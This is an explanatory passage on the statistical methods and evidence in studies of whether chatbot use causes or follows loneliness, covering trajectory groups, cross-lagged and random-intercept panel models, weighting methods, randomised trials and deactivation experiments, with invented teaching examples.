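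Another reason the simpler method tends to find false groups is that it ignores differences between people in the same group. Mésidor, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested it on six simulated datasets in *Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?*. In one dataset, 500 people were spread evenly around a single rising trend, and the method divided them into three groups. Another had no patterns over time, and the method found four groups. A model that let people in the same group have different starting levels correctly found no separate groups in either dataset.

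A common check did not detect these errors. On average, people seemed to have at least an 83% chance of belonging to their assigned group, above the usual minimum of 70%. Clarity of assignment was more useful because it was 0.65 and 0.66 in the two datasets, below the 0.80 that Mésidor and colleagues consider good. The Dutch social media study used the same method and had a clarity of 0.72, above its own minimum of 0.70 but below 0.80.

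But no single check is enough. In a dataset with three real groups whose members drifted further apart over time, the method found six groups with a clarity of 0.87. Each dataset was simulated only once, so the results show that these errors can happen, but not how often.

Herle and colleagues recommend starting with a one-group model that gives each person their own starting level and slope. If the estimated slopes form one smooth spread, extra groups may only be dividing it into slices. If some people form a separate cluster that is getting worse, the case for groups is stronger. Researchers should also check whether different models find similar groups, and whether groups found in one half of the sample fit the other half.

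Worse outcomes in the rising group do not prove that it is a distinct group. If slopes vary smoothly and people who worsen faster also become more depressed, a researcher who labeled the top 10% "increasing" would find more depression among them even though the cut-off was arbitrary. A better test is whether group membership predicts depression after accounting for each person's starting level and slope.

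### A group is not a type of person

Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) note that researchers often want to treat trajectory groups as real subpopulations. The groups can also be a convenient summary of continuous variation, as when a doctor divides patients into those with low, normal and high blood pressure.

Even if a group is real, its name describes only its average. Suppose an "increasing" group worsens by 1 point a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point across its members' slopes. About 16% of its members would be improving, so calling them "increasers" would be wrong, and telling them they were on a path to addiction could harm them.

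Merging groups can make the types look even more distinct. Li and Wei (2026), in *Heterogeneous development trajectories of adolescent internet gaming disorder*, found four paths among 1,852 Chinese adolescents surveyed three times in a year. They combined two groups with low, steady symptoms into a "normal" group and compared it with an "addiction" group, whose symptoms started high and rose. They left the fourth group out of the comparison.

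Longer studies also provide evidence against fixed types. *Structure and stability of internet gaming disorder from childhood to late adolescence*, a five-wave birth cohort study, found that the harm children experienced from gaming at age 10 barely predicted the harm they experienced at 16 or 18 (correlations of 0.09 to 0.11). Harm predicted later harm somewhat better over two years (correlations of 0.19 to 0.37).

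The size of the rising group also varies greatly between studies. *Co-developmental trajectories of specific problematic usage of the internet* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which problems with social media rose in 76% of 357 Chinese adolescents, and another in which they rose in 31% of 4,285 American adolescents. In the gaming studies, the rising groups ranged from 3% to 10%. Some variation is unsurprising because the studies used different questionnaires and participants of different ages. But the 10% found by Coyne and colleagues is not a reliable estimate of how many chatbot users will get worse. The more dependable finding is that a minority can deteriorate while the average stays flat or improves.

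### What a trajectory study of chatbot users would need

Two waves are too few to estimate a growth trajectory, because a straight line passes exactly through any two scores and researchers cannot tell real change from error. The follow-up survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues has this limitation. With three waves, researchers can estimate a straight line and some error, but a curve with a *t*² term would again pass exactly through every person's scores. *Psychopathological Risk During Adolescent Study-Abroad*, which measured exchange students three times, used only straight lines for this reason.

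Three survey waves can also miss a change entirely. In the invented loneliness table, the user who was less lonely only in the first two months would score 40 at the start, week 12 and week 24. Steady accumulation and a threshold effect would also look almost the same, with scores of 40, 46 and 52 for the first and 40, 47 and 52 for the second.

For a straight line, the length of the study matters even more than the number of waves. If each score contains random error with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of one person's slope is σ / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t̄* is the average time of the surveys. With an error of 3 points per score, this gives:

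| Survey schedule | Standard error of one person's slope |
|---|---|
| 3 waves over one year | 4.2 points a year |
| 13 monthly waves over one year | 2.7 points a year |
| 3 waves over two years | 2.1 points a year |
| 25 monthly waves over two years | 1.0 point a year |

After one year, even monthly surveys could not reliably identify a user who was getting lonelier by 2 points a year, but after two years they would be much more reliable. A sensible schedule would therefore be to survey users before the first conversation and after one, two and four weeks, to capture early changes, and then monthly for at least two years.

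Participants should be new users, so that time zero is the start of use for everyone. If a study mixes new users with people in their third year, one person's early benefit and another's later decline could appear in the same wave and cancel out. Recruiting new users every month rather than all at once would also help separate the effects of chatbot updates from those of length of use. If the chatbot is updated in June and loneliness jumps that month both for people in their second month of use and for people in their eighth, the update is a more likely cause than the length of use.

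The sample has to include enough people from the group of most interest. If 4% of users get worse, a study that retains 5,000 people will include 200 who do. With 200 people, the margin of error for the group's average depression score would be about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for a group of 39. Splitting the sample in half to check the groups would leave about 100 of the people who got worse in each half.

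The usual 5% minimum for group size makes less sense in very large samples. When Peng and colleagues analysed only the 14,214 gamers who had taken part in a follow-up, a five-group model fitted better than a four-group model, and its smallest group was 1.6% of the sample, or about 227 people. That is almost six times as many as in the rising group of the study by Coyne and colleagues. A chatbot study should set a minimum number of people as well as a minimum percentage.

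Researchers should track chatbot use, loneliness and problematic use together, and also ask about other media. Li, Li and colleagues surveyed 1,975 Chinese pupils about games, social media and short videos, and found that 15.5% had persistent problems with games while their problems with social media were easing. Problems with chatbots could similarly replace a user's older problems with other media, and researchers who asked only about chatbots would record this as new harm.

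Because the results depend so much on researchers' choices, researchers should register their plan before seeing the data. The plan should name the main outcome, the curve shapes and maximum number of groups they will try, the rule for choosing among the resulting models, and how they will handle missing answers. They should also publish the results for every number of groups they try, as Boer and colleagues did.

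Boer and colleagues had also registered their plan and reported where they departed from it. They had intended to predict each pupil's group from psychological measures in the first wave, but used averages over all four waves instead. Low life satisfaction averaged over four years may therefore partly be a consequence of problematic use.

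## Does chatbot use make people lonelier, or do lonely people use chatbots more?

Following a chatbot user over time can show that they became lonelier, but not whether chatbot use caused the loneliness or resulted from it. Surveys that question the same people several times can show which tends to change first. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the first change caused the second.

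### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times at four-month intervals. Half of the participants lived in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least once, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

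In each wave, participants said how often in the past four months they had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in any given wave, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. Participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they felt, and a broader set of questions about social connection. The two measures gave different results:

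| Measure | Link to chatbot use four months later | Link from chatbot use four months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | More isolated people later used chatbots more | People who used chatbots more later felt more isolated |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Less connected people later used chatbots more | No significant link |

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, because it held for both measures, while the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness comes from one question.

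In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbot use is less likely to change it within months. This is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be due to chance, and the lack of a significant result for connection does not show that chatbots have no effect on it. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, which usually means that researchers did not commit to specific tests before seeing the data.

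### The cross-lagged model

The most common way to study two-way links like these is a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each person's loneliness *L* and chatbot use *U* from both scores in the previous wave:

*L*(*i*, *t*) = *a* × *L*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *b* × *U*(*i*, *t* − 1) + error

*U*(*i*, *t*) = *c* × *U*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *d* × *L*(*i*, *t* − 1) + error

Here *i* is the person and *t* is the wave. The numbers *a* and *c* measure how much each score persists from one wave to the next. The cross-lagged effects are *b*, from earlier use to later loneliness, and *d*, from earlier loneliness to later use. Suppose two people have the same loneliness score in January, but one uses a chatbot 2 hours more per week. If *b* is 0.5, the model predicts that this person will score 1 point higher on loneliness than the other in May.

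The model adjusts for loneliness in the previous wave, which may seem to deal with the fact that some people are always lonelier than others. It doesn't, because one score is a poor guide to a person's usual level. Take two invented users whose chatbot use never changes:

| | Weekly use | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 10 hours | 64 | 50 | 64 | 62 | 60 |
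| Dan | 2 hours | 36 | 50 | 36 | 38 | 40 |

In wave 2, Cara was having an unusually good month and Dan an unusually bad one, so both scored 50 for loneliness. By wave 3, both were back near their usual levels, and Cara, the heavier user, scored 28 points higher than Dan. The cross-lagged analysis is a comparison of people who were equally lonely in wave 2, so this gap becomes an estimate of 3.5 points for each extra weekly hour of chatbot use, even though neither person had changed their use.

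Real data often contain lasting differences like this. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* fitted the model to random pairs of moderately correlated variables from a large longitudinal study and found a significant cross-lagged effect in 98% of them. The median effect was also larger than the median in published research. Some of the effects may have been real, but a significant result is weak evidence of a cause when almost any pair of correlated variables produces one.

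### Taking out each person's stable level

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the simpler model can even get the direction of an effect wrong. They proposed a version that first separates each person's stable level from their changes, called the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* writes the split as a sum of three parts, which for loneliness and chatbot use gives:

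*L*(*i*, *t*) = *μ*<sub>*L*</sub>(*t*) + *B*<sub>*L*</sub>(*i*) + *W*<sub>*L*</sub>(*i*, *t*)

*U*(*i*, *t*) = *μ*<sub>*U*</sub>(*t*) + *B*<sub>*U*</sub>(*i*) + *W*<sub>*U*</sub>(*i*, *t*)

The first part, *μ*, is the average of the whole group in that wave. *B* is how far the person usually is from the group average, and *W* is how far the person is from their own usual level in that wave. For Cara and Dan in wave 2, the split is:

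| | Score | Group average | Stable difference | Temporary difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara's loneliness | 50 | 50 | +10 | −10 |
| Dan's loneliness | 50 | 50 | −10 | +10 |
| Cara's weekly use | 10 | 6 | +4 | 0 |
| Dan's weekly use | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |

The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the last column:

*W*<sub>*L*</sub>(*i*, *t*) = *a* × *W*<sub>*L*</sub>(*i*, *t* − 1) + *b* × *W*<sub>*U*</sub>(*i*, *t* − 1) + error

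The second equation changes in the same way. Only people whose use varies can show the effect of changes in use, so Cara and Dan, who never departed from their usual amount, provide no information about *b*. The false effect of 3.5 points therefore disappears.

This model needs at least three waves of data, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out, but Zhang and colleagues' follow-up survey of Character.AI users had only two. After adjusting for earlier wellbeing and use at follow-up, they found no significant direct link between intensive use at the start and wellbeing a year later. But people who were using the chatbot intensively at follow-up had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person, which they interpret as support for displacement.

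The order of events is unclear, however, because current use, time with others and later wellbeing were all measured in the same survey. The researchers had not measured time with others in the first wave, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. The results would fit equally well if people lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot. The estimated link through time with others was also small, with one standard deviation more use corresponding to 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing.

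Statisticians still disagree about how often to use the random-intercept model. Lucas (2023) argues in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* that the simpler cross-lagged panel model is very likely to find false effects under realistic conditions. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that researchers can often adjust for measured characteristics instead of using a random intercept. Simulations in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* found bias in the simpler model when a confounder was missing, and in models like the random-intercept one when their assumptions were wrong.

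Removing each person's stable level can also hide cumulative effects. Suppose Cara's usual loneliness score was 50 before she began using a chatbot, and three years of use raised it to 60. A one-year study that starts now would count those 10 points as part of her stable level and remove them. It could still detect what happens when she uses the chatbot more than usual, but not the harm already done. A finding of no effect from this model is therefore weak evidence against slow harm, unless the study began before its participants started using chatbots.

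### Six waves in Finland

A longer study found no delayed effect in either direction between compulsive internet use and loneliness. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (Marttila, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) used six surveys of 753 Finnish adults, taken every six months from 2021 to 2023, which scored compulsive internet use from 0 to 56 and loneliness from 0 to 6. More than three-quarters of the variation in each score came from lasting differences between people. Such differences make the simpler cross-lagged model's results misleading.

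A dynamic panel model also removes stable differences between people, but it can include links within the same wave. In this model, loneliness was 0.14 standard deviations higher when problematic use in the same wave was one standard deviation higher. The difference is small in practice, because people's problematic use typically differed from their own average by 3.7 points, which would correspond to about 0.1 points of loneliness.

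The estimated effect of problematic use on loneliness was −0.04 standard deviations after six months (plausible range −0.09 to 0.02) and 0.06 after 12 months (−0.02 to 0.13). Marttila and colleagues cite a guideline under which 0.12 is a large effect for models of this type. Their study therefore makes a large effect unlikely after six months, but the 12-month range just includes one. The estimated effects of loneliness on later problematic use were also close to zero.

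Marttila and colleagues describe the same-wave link between problematic internet use and loneliness as reciprocal, which overstates their evidence. They fitted one model in which problematic use affected loneliness and another in which loneliness affected problematic use. If only loneliness had an effect, the two scores would still rise together, and the first model could falsely show an effect of internet use.

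The study also addresses the fear that loneliness and internet use keep making each other worse. In the model, if a person's problematic use stayed high, loneliness would settle at 0.138 / (1 − 0.047) = 0.145 standard deviations above its usual level. Here 0.138 is the effect within a wave and 0.047 is the share of a rise in loneliness that carries over to the next wave. Almost all of the increase would therefore come in the first wave.

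Loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other without spiraling upward. Suppose that by the next wave, half of any rise in one remains and the other has gone up by a tenth of the original rise. If loneliness jumps by 1 point, it is still 0.26 points higher two waves later, compared with 0.25 if chatbot use had no effect on it. Folk and Dunn's results could therefore be correct in both directions without users becoming steadily lonelier.

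### How the gap between waves changes the answer

The Finnish study may have found no delayed effects because six months is too long a gap between measurements. Marttila and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the methodologists Gollob and Reichardt. Aspirin does nothing within minutes, works strongly after a few hours and has little effect the next day, so someone who measured headaches only the next day would conclude that it doesn't work.

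For a chatbot, suppose that a month of unusually heavy use raises loneliness by 4 points a month later, and that half of the remaining effect disappears every month after that:

| Gap between surveys | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 points |
| 4 months | 0.5 points |
| 6 months | 0.1 points |
| 12 months | Almost 0 |

When surveys are six months apart, an effect of heavy use on loneliness could appear only as a correlation within a single survey. Marttila and colleagues describe someone who starts using the internet heavily four months after the first survey and feels lonelier a month later. Both scores are high at the six-month survey, so the model cannot show that the heavy use came first.

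A gap between measurements can also make an immediate effect look delayed. Suppose each extra point of loneliness adds 0.4 hours of chatbot use in the same month and has no later effect of its own, but half of any rise in loneliness lasts into the next month. A model that leaves out same-month effects will estimate that each point adds 0.2 hours a month later (0.5 × 0.4), but only because people who were lonely last month are often still lonely now. For a developer deciding when to offer help, last month's score would then be useful only as a sign of how lonely the person is today.

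The gap is also imprecise because each question covers a period of time. Folk and Dunn asked about the previous four months, so a conversation and a feeling of isolation that they linked across "four months" could have been a day apart or nearly eight months apart. Their results don't necessarily conflict with the Finnish ones, because the studies differed in timing and because Folk and Dunn studied social use of chatbots, while Marttila and colleagues studied compulsive use of the internet in general.

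In *These are not the effects you are looking for*, Rohrer and Murayama (2023) advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before choosing the gap between surveys. Shorter gaps are not always better, because asking people about their mood many times a day may change it. A chatbot study could add a week of daily questions to some of its monthly surveys. It could then estimate effects over a day, a month and a year separately, rather than assume they are the same.

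### When something else changes

An event such as a break-up can confound even a within-person comparison. If researchers had not recorded the event, switching between the models above would not fix this.

Adjusting for earlier loneliness may not help either. Suppose a break-up in January leads someone to use a chatbot every night right away, but they don't feel lonely until April because friends visit often at first. A survey at the end of January records high chatbot use and normal loneliness, and the next survey, in May, records higher loneliness. The chatbot looks like the cause because the use came first and the earlier loneliness score doesn't reflect the break-up. Rohrer and Murayama describe the same problem using the example of parties, which make people talkative at once and happier over several days.

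Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving home, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a break-up tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. This makes break-ups a less likely explanation for the results, although the surveys could have missed a burst of chatbot use that ended within weeks. In Finland, Marttila and colleagues added general mental health and stress to their models, and the main estimates changed only slightly. Both checks are worth copying, but neither can rule out the effect of an event or feeling that the survey left out.

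### When loneliness is both a cause and a result

Even if researchers record everything relevant, ordinary adjustment can fail when loneliness is both a result of chatbot use and a cause of it. In *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, loneliness is a step between ChatGPT use and wellbeing, but it may also lead to more use later. Adjusting for loneliness may therefore remove part of the chatbot's effect, but without that adjustment, researchers mix the effect with the reasons people use chatbots.

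Suppose 400 people start using a chatbot in spring, a random half of them heavily and the rest lightly. By June, 60% of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 20% of the light users. Lonely people then have a 75% chance of using the chatbot heavily over the summer, and everyone else has a 25% chance. In September, each person's loneliness score is 40, plus 20 if they were lonely in June and 2 if they used the chatbot heavily over the summer.

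The true effect of heavy use in both seasons, compared with light use in both, is 10 points. Spring use accounts for 8 of them, because it made an extra 40% of people lonely in June (0.4 × 20), and summer use adds the other 2. Two obvious comparisons both miss this:

- People who used the chatbot heavily throughout average 58.4 in September, and those who used it lightly throughout average 41.5. The difference of 16.8 points (before rounding) is too large, because lonely people were more likely to choose heavy use in summer.
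- Among people who were equally lonely in June, the difference is only 2 points. This is too small, because the comparison removes the loneliness that spring use caused.

A marginal structural model, a method from epidemiology, solves this with weights. Each person counts more if their use was unusual for someone with their recorded history. In this example, the weight is 1 divided by the chance of the summer use that the person actually had:

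| Use in both seasons | In June | People | September score | Chance of their summer use | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Lonely | 90 | 62 | 75% | 1.33 | 120 |
| Heavy | Not lonely | 20 | 42 | 25% | 4 | 80 |
| Light | Lonely | 10 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 40 |
| Light | Not lonely | 120 | 40 | 75% | 1.33 | 160 |

After weighting, 60% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users were lonely in June, the same percentages as in the full spring groups. June loneliness no longer affects who ends up in each summer group, but the loneliness that spring use caused remains. The weighted averages are 54 and 44, a difference of 10 points, which is correct.

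With more waves, researchers multiply the weights from each wave. A common formula, similar to the one in *Combining artificial neural networks and a marginal structural model*, is:

weight(*i*) = Π *P*(*U*(*i*, *t*) | earlier use) / *P*(*U*(*i*, *t*) | earlier use and earlier loneliness)

Π is the product of the ratios for all waves, and *P* is the probability of the person's actual chatbot use. The denominator can also include sleep, stress and anything else the researchers recorded. The numerator keeps the weights from growing too large. Without it, a person whose use had a 25% probability in each of six waves would count as 4,096 people. Researchers can then compare people by total use or by the weighted exposure score that epidemiologists use for medicines.

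The method relies on four assumptions, which *Long-term Exposure to Neighborhood Deprivation and Intimate Partner Violence Among Women* sets out for a British cohort. The first is that researchers have measured every confounder. If depression drives both chatbot use and loneliness but researchers didn't measure it, the weights cannot correct for it.

Exposure must also be clearly defined. "Heavy use" is vague if it includes both detective stories and requests for comfort. Every kind of person must also have some chance of each level of use. If all lonely people used the chatbot heavily, there would be no lonely light users to give extra weight. Even in the example, 10 people represent 40, so a few unusual answers could change the result. The statistical models that produce the weights and the final estimate must also be correct.

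Rohrer and Murayama think marginal structural models are promising and that psychologists have not yet recognised their value. In studies of chatbot use, these models would work best alongside a within-person model, which controls for stable traits, even unmeasured ones. An unrecorded event could still bias the results of both, so researchers also need trials that randomly assign chatbot use.

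## What happens when people are randomly assigned to use chatbots, or to stop?

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to use a chatbot or not. If they toss a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of people who are shy, depressed or recently out of a relationship, and of people with troubles the researchers never asked about. If the chatbot group is lonelier a month later by more than chance would explain, the instruction to use the chatbot caused the difference.

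These experiments randomly assign people instructions to use a chatbot or to stop, but some people ignore them. Participants also know which group they are in, so those who expect a chatbot to help may rate themselves less lonely for that reason alone.

Trials also tend to be short, which makes gradual effects harder to detect. If everyone in the chatbot group grew lonelier by half a point a week, like the invented user, while the comparison group stayed level, the groups would differ by 2 points at week 4 and 12 points at week 24. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at week 4, but only about 11 per group at week 24. A four-week trial of any size would miss harm that began only after eight weeks of use.

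### Does the early relief last?

Early experiments found that chatbots could relieve loneliness over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024, reports that people felt significantly less lonely after a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the effect was about as large as that of talking to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People also felt less lonely when they talked to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week.

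In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment with a more demanding comparison, texting a human peer. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, some texted another first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

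Students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But only those who had texted another student were less lonely after two weeks, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. 404 Media reported that students sent eight to ten messages a day in both kinds of chat, so they had not put less effort into talking to Sam.

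Unlike a human partner, Sam could not become a friend on campus. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. Sam may still have had a small benefit that the study did not detect. With about 100 students per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

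### Word games, ordinary life and campus counselling

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games alone for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants completed four surveys, which included the UCLA loneliness scale and 18 questions about their social lives. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. This trial, too, was small enough that it could have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations.

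Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the chatbot affects people's social lives because they see it as humanlike. However, their main measure of impact didn't distinguish benefit from harm, so a user who thought Replika had helped their marriage could score the same as one who thought it had damaged theirs. Participants were also not randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike. Those who did had started with a stronger desire for company, which could also have changed how they behaved towards other people.

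A much larger trial found harm. It had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The group that talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

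The trial's size makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it also means that a statistically significant effect could be small. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the trial's registration, gives a target of 8,000 people finishing, which the researchers calculated would let them detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. They measured loneliness with three questions, scored from 3 to 9 in total. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a difference of 0.06 would equal one person in eleven giving an answer one point lonelier on one question.

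It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI, because people told to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day also think about those matters every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", but a month of writing about one's troubles in a diary might do the same. A third group assigned to keep a diary would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of thinking about personal matters, as the journal did for Li and colleagues.

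The longest trial had the most favourable result. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes this trial, in which Lu and Guo studied 120 Chinese students with severe loneliness. Students randomly assigned to use Replika followed a detailed plan that included regularly sharing their emotional state, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. The others had access to counselling and campus mental health events, and the researchers encouraged teachers to pay attention to their needs. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious than the others.

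Any natural recovery from a low point would have happened in both groups. But the students probably knew which treatment the researchers were testing, and they reported their own loneliness. The Replika group also had a structured programme to follow, while the others had services they could use or ignore, so some of the benefit may have come from the structure.

### Nobody assigned the heavy use

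*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). None of the conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

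Only the first of these findings comes from random assignment, though journalists have often reported the second as if it did too. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025), for example, described the study as a randomised clinical trial and reported that loneliness rises with the number of interactions. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how much to talk beyond the daily minimum.

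An invented trial shows how the same pattern could arise if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Suppose every condition contains 300 people, all with a loneliness score of 40. During the month, 60 people in each condition fall out with a friend. They talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and end with a score of 50, while the other 240 talk for 5 minutes and stay at 40:

| | People | Daily use | Loneliness at the start | Loneliness at the end |
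|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell out with a friend | 60 | 15 minutes | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 240 | 5 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| Whole condition | 300 | 7 minutes | 40 | 42 |

Average loneliness ends at 42 in every condition, so the researchers find no effect of condition. Heavy users end 10 points lonelier than light users, and adjusting for starting loneliness doesn't change this gap because everyone started at the same score.

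The same figures would fit a chatbot that harms people who use it for 15 minutes a day. Researchers would have to assign the amount of use to tell these explanations apart, for example by asking some people to talk for 5 minutes a day and others for 30.

The trial also cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, since all nine groups used one. If every version had made people lonelier by the same amount, the groups would still not have differed.

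### Taking the chatbot away

Many people already use chatbots, so researchers can also pay a random group of them to stop. Economists have used such deactivation experiments to study Facebook and Instagram. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 625 American ChatGPT users. A random group of 306 gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other 319, the comparison group, did so for one day. Asking both groups to abstain made their experiences more alike at the start and gave the comparison group less reason to guess the study's purpose or drop out.

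A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. To detect use of other chatbots on phones, the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports. Among people in the long-abstinence group who finished the two weeks, 81% followed the rules throughout.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group assigned to abstain from chatbots for two weeks than in the comparison group. The reported significance implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be close to zero. On the full UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the estimate would be 1.2 points. This average includes people who broke the rules. If the assignment had no effect on them, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.12 standard deviations.

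The abstaining group also saw more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). In short daily surveys, the gap between the groups in the number of people they interacted with grew by 0.014 standard deviations a day, or about 0.2 over the fortnight. The abstaining group did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the gap in socialising time also grew. Working time, mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

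When the researchers asked the abstaining group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. In 8% of the answers, people said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues with things they would normally have asked an AI, such as a recipe. Asking a chatbot practical questions may therefore reduce people's contact with others, even if they don't feel that it has replaced anyone.

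Two weeks after the long abstinence ended, the abstaining group was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This does not show that the benefit grew, because the plausible ranges of the earlier and later estimates overlap widely and only 442 people answered the later survey. The abstaining group also reported using AI less than the comparison group, but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records of people who shared them. The lasting benefit could come from continued lower use or from contacts they had renewed while abstaining.

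Attrition is a larger concern. About 86% of the abstaining group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the others. The abstainers could earn an $80 bonus and the others only $5.71, which probably explains the gap. The results were similar after a statistical adjustment for people who left, but the adjustment could use only what the researchers had measured.

### What stopping can reveal about accumulated harm

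A deactivation trial measures what changes when people stop, which may differ from what years of use have done to them. Here are four invented users, each with two years of use behind them:

| Effect of two years of use | Loneliness before first use | After two years | Two weeks after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that reverses quickly | 40 | 50 | 42 |
| Harm that reverses slowly | 40 | 50 | 49 |
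| Lasting harm | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| No harm, but the user misses the chatbot | 40 | 40 | 44 |

Researchers who run a deactivation trial see only the last two columns. They would detect the first user's harm, barely detect the second user's and miss the third user's entirely. The fourth user's result would make the chatbot look beneficial, although the extra loneliness may be a temporary reaction to losing it. If someone has lost a friendship because of chatbot use, two weeks is very little time to rebuild it.

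One result from Zhao and colleagues does hint that effects accumulate over time. Abstaining reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while the amount of time they spent on AI each day made no difference. AI may have become a bigger part of longer-term users' routines. But people were not randomly assigned to open accounts early or late. Early adopters may differ in age, work or personality, and any of these could affect how they respond to two weeks without AI.

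The trial is weaker evidence about companion chatbots than its title might suggest. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A fifth had never used AI socially. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company every night would lose that company by stopping, and might well feel lonelier at first.

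The most attached users were also unlikely to take part. Everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person in love with a chatbot would probably have refused. Researchers who want to study companion users could ask people how much money they would accept to stop, offer different amounts, and report whom they failed to recruit. For some users, it may be safer to test a gradual reduction than a sudden stop.

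### When a company changes the chatbot

Companies sometimes interrupt companionship without planning an experiment. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, which was part of what some users regarded as a romantic relationship. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, 54,861 posts in all.

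The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

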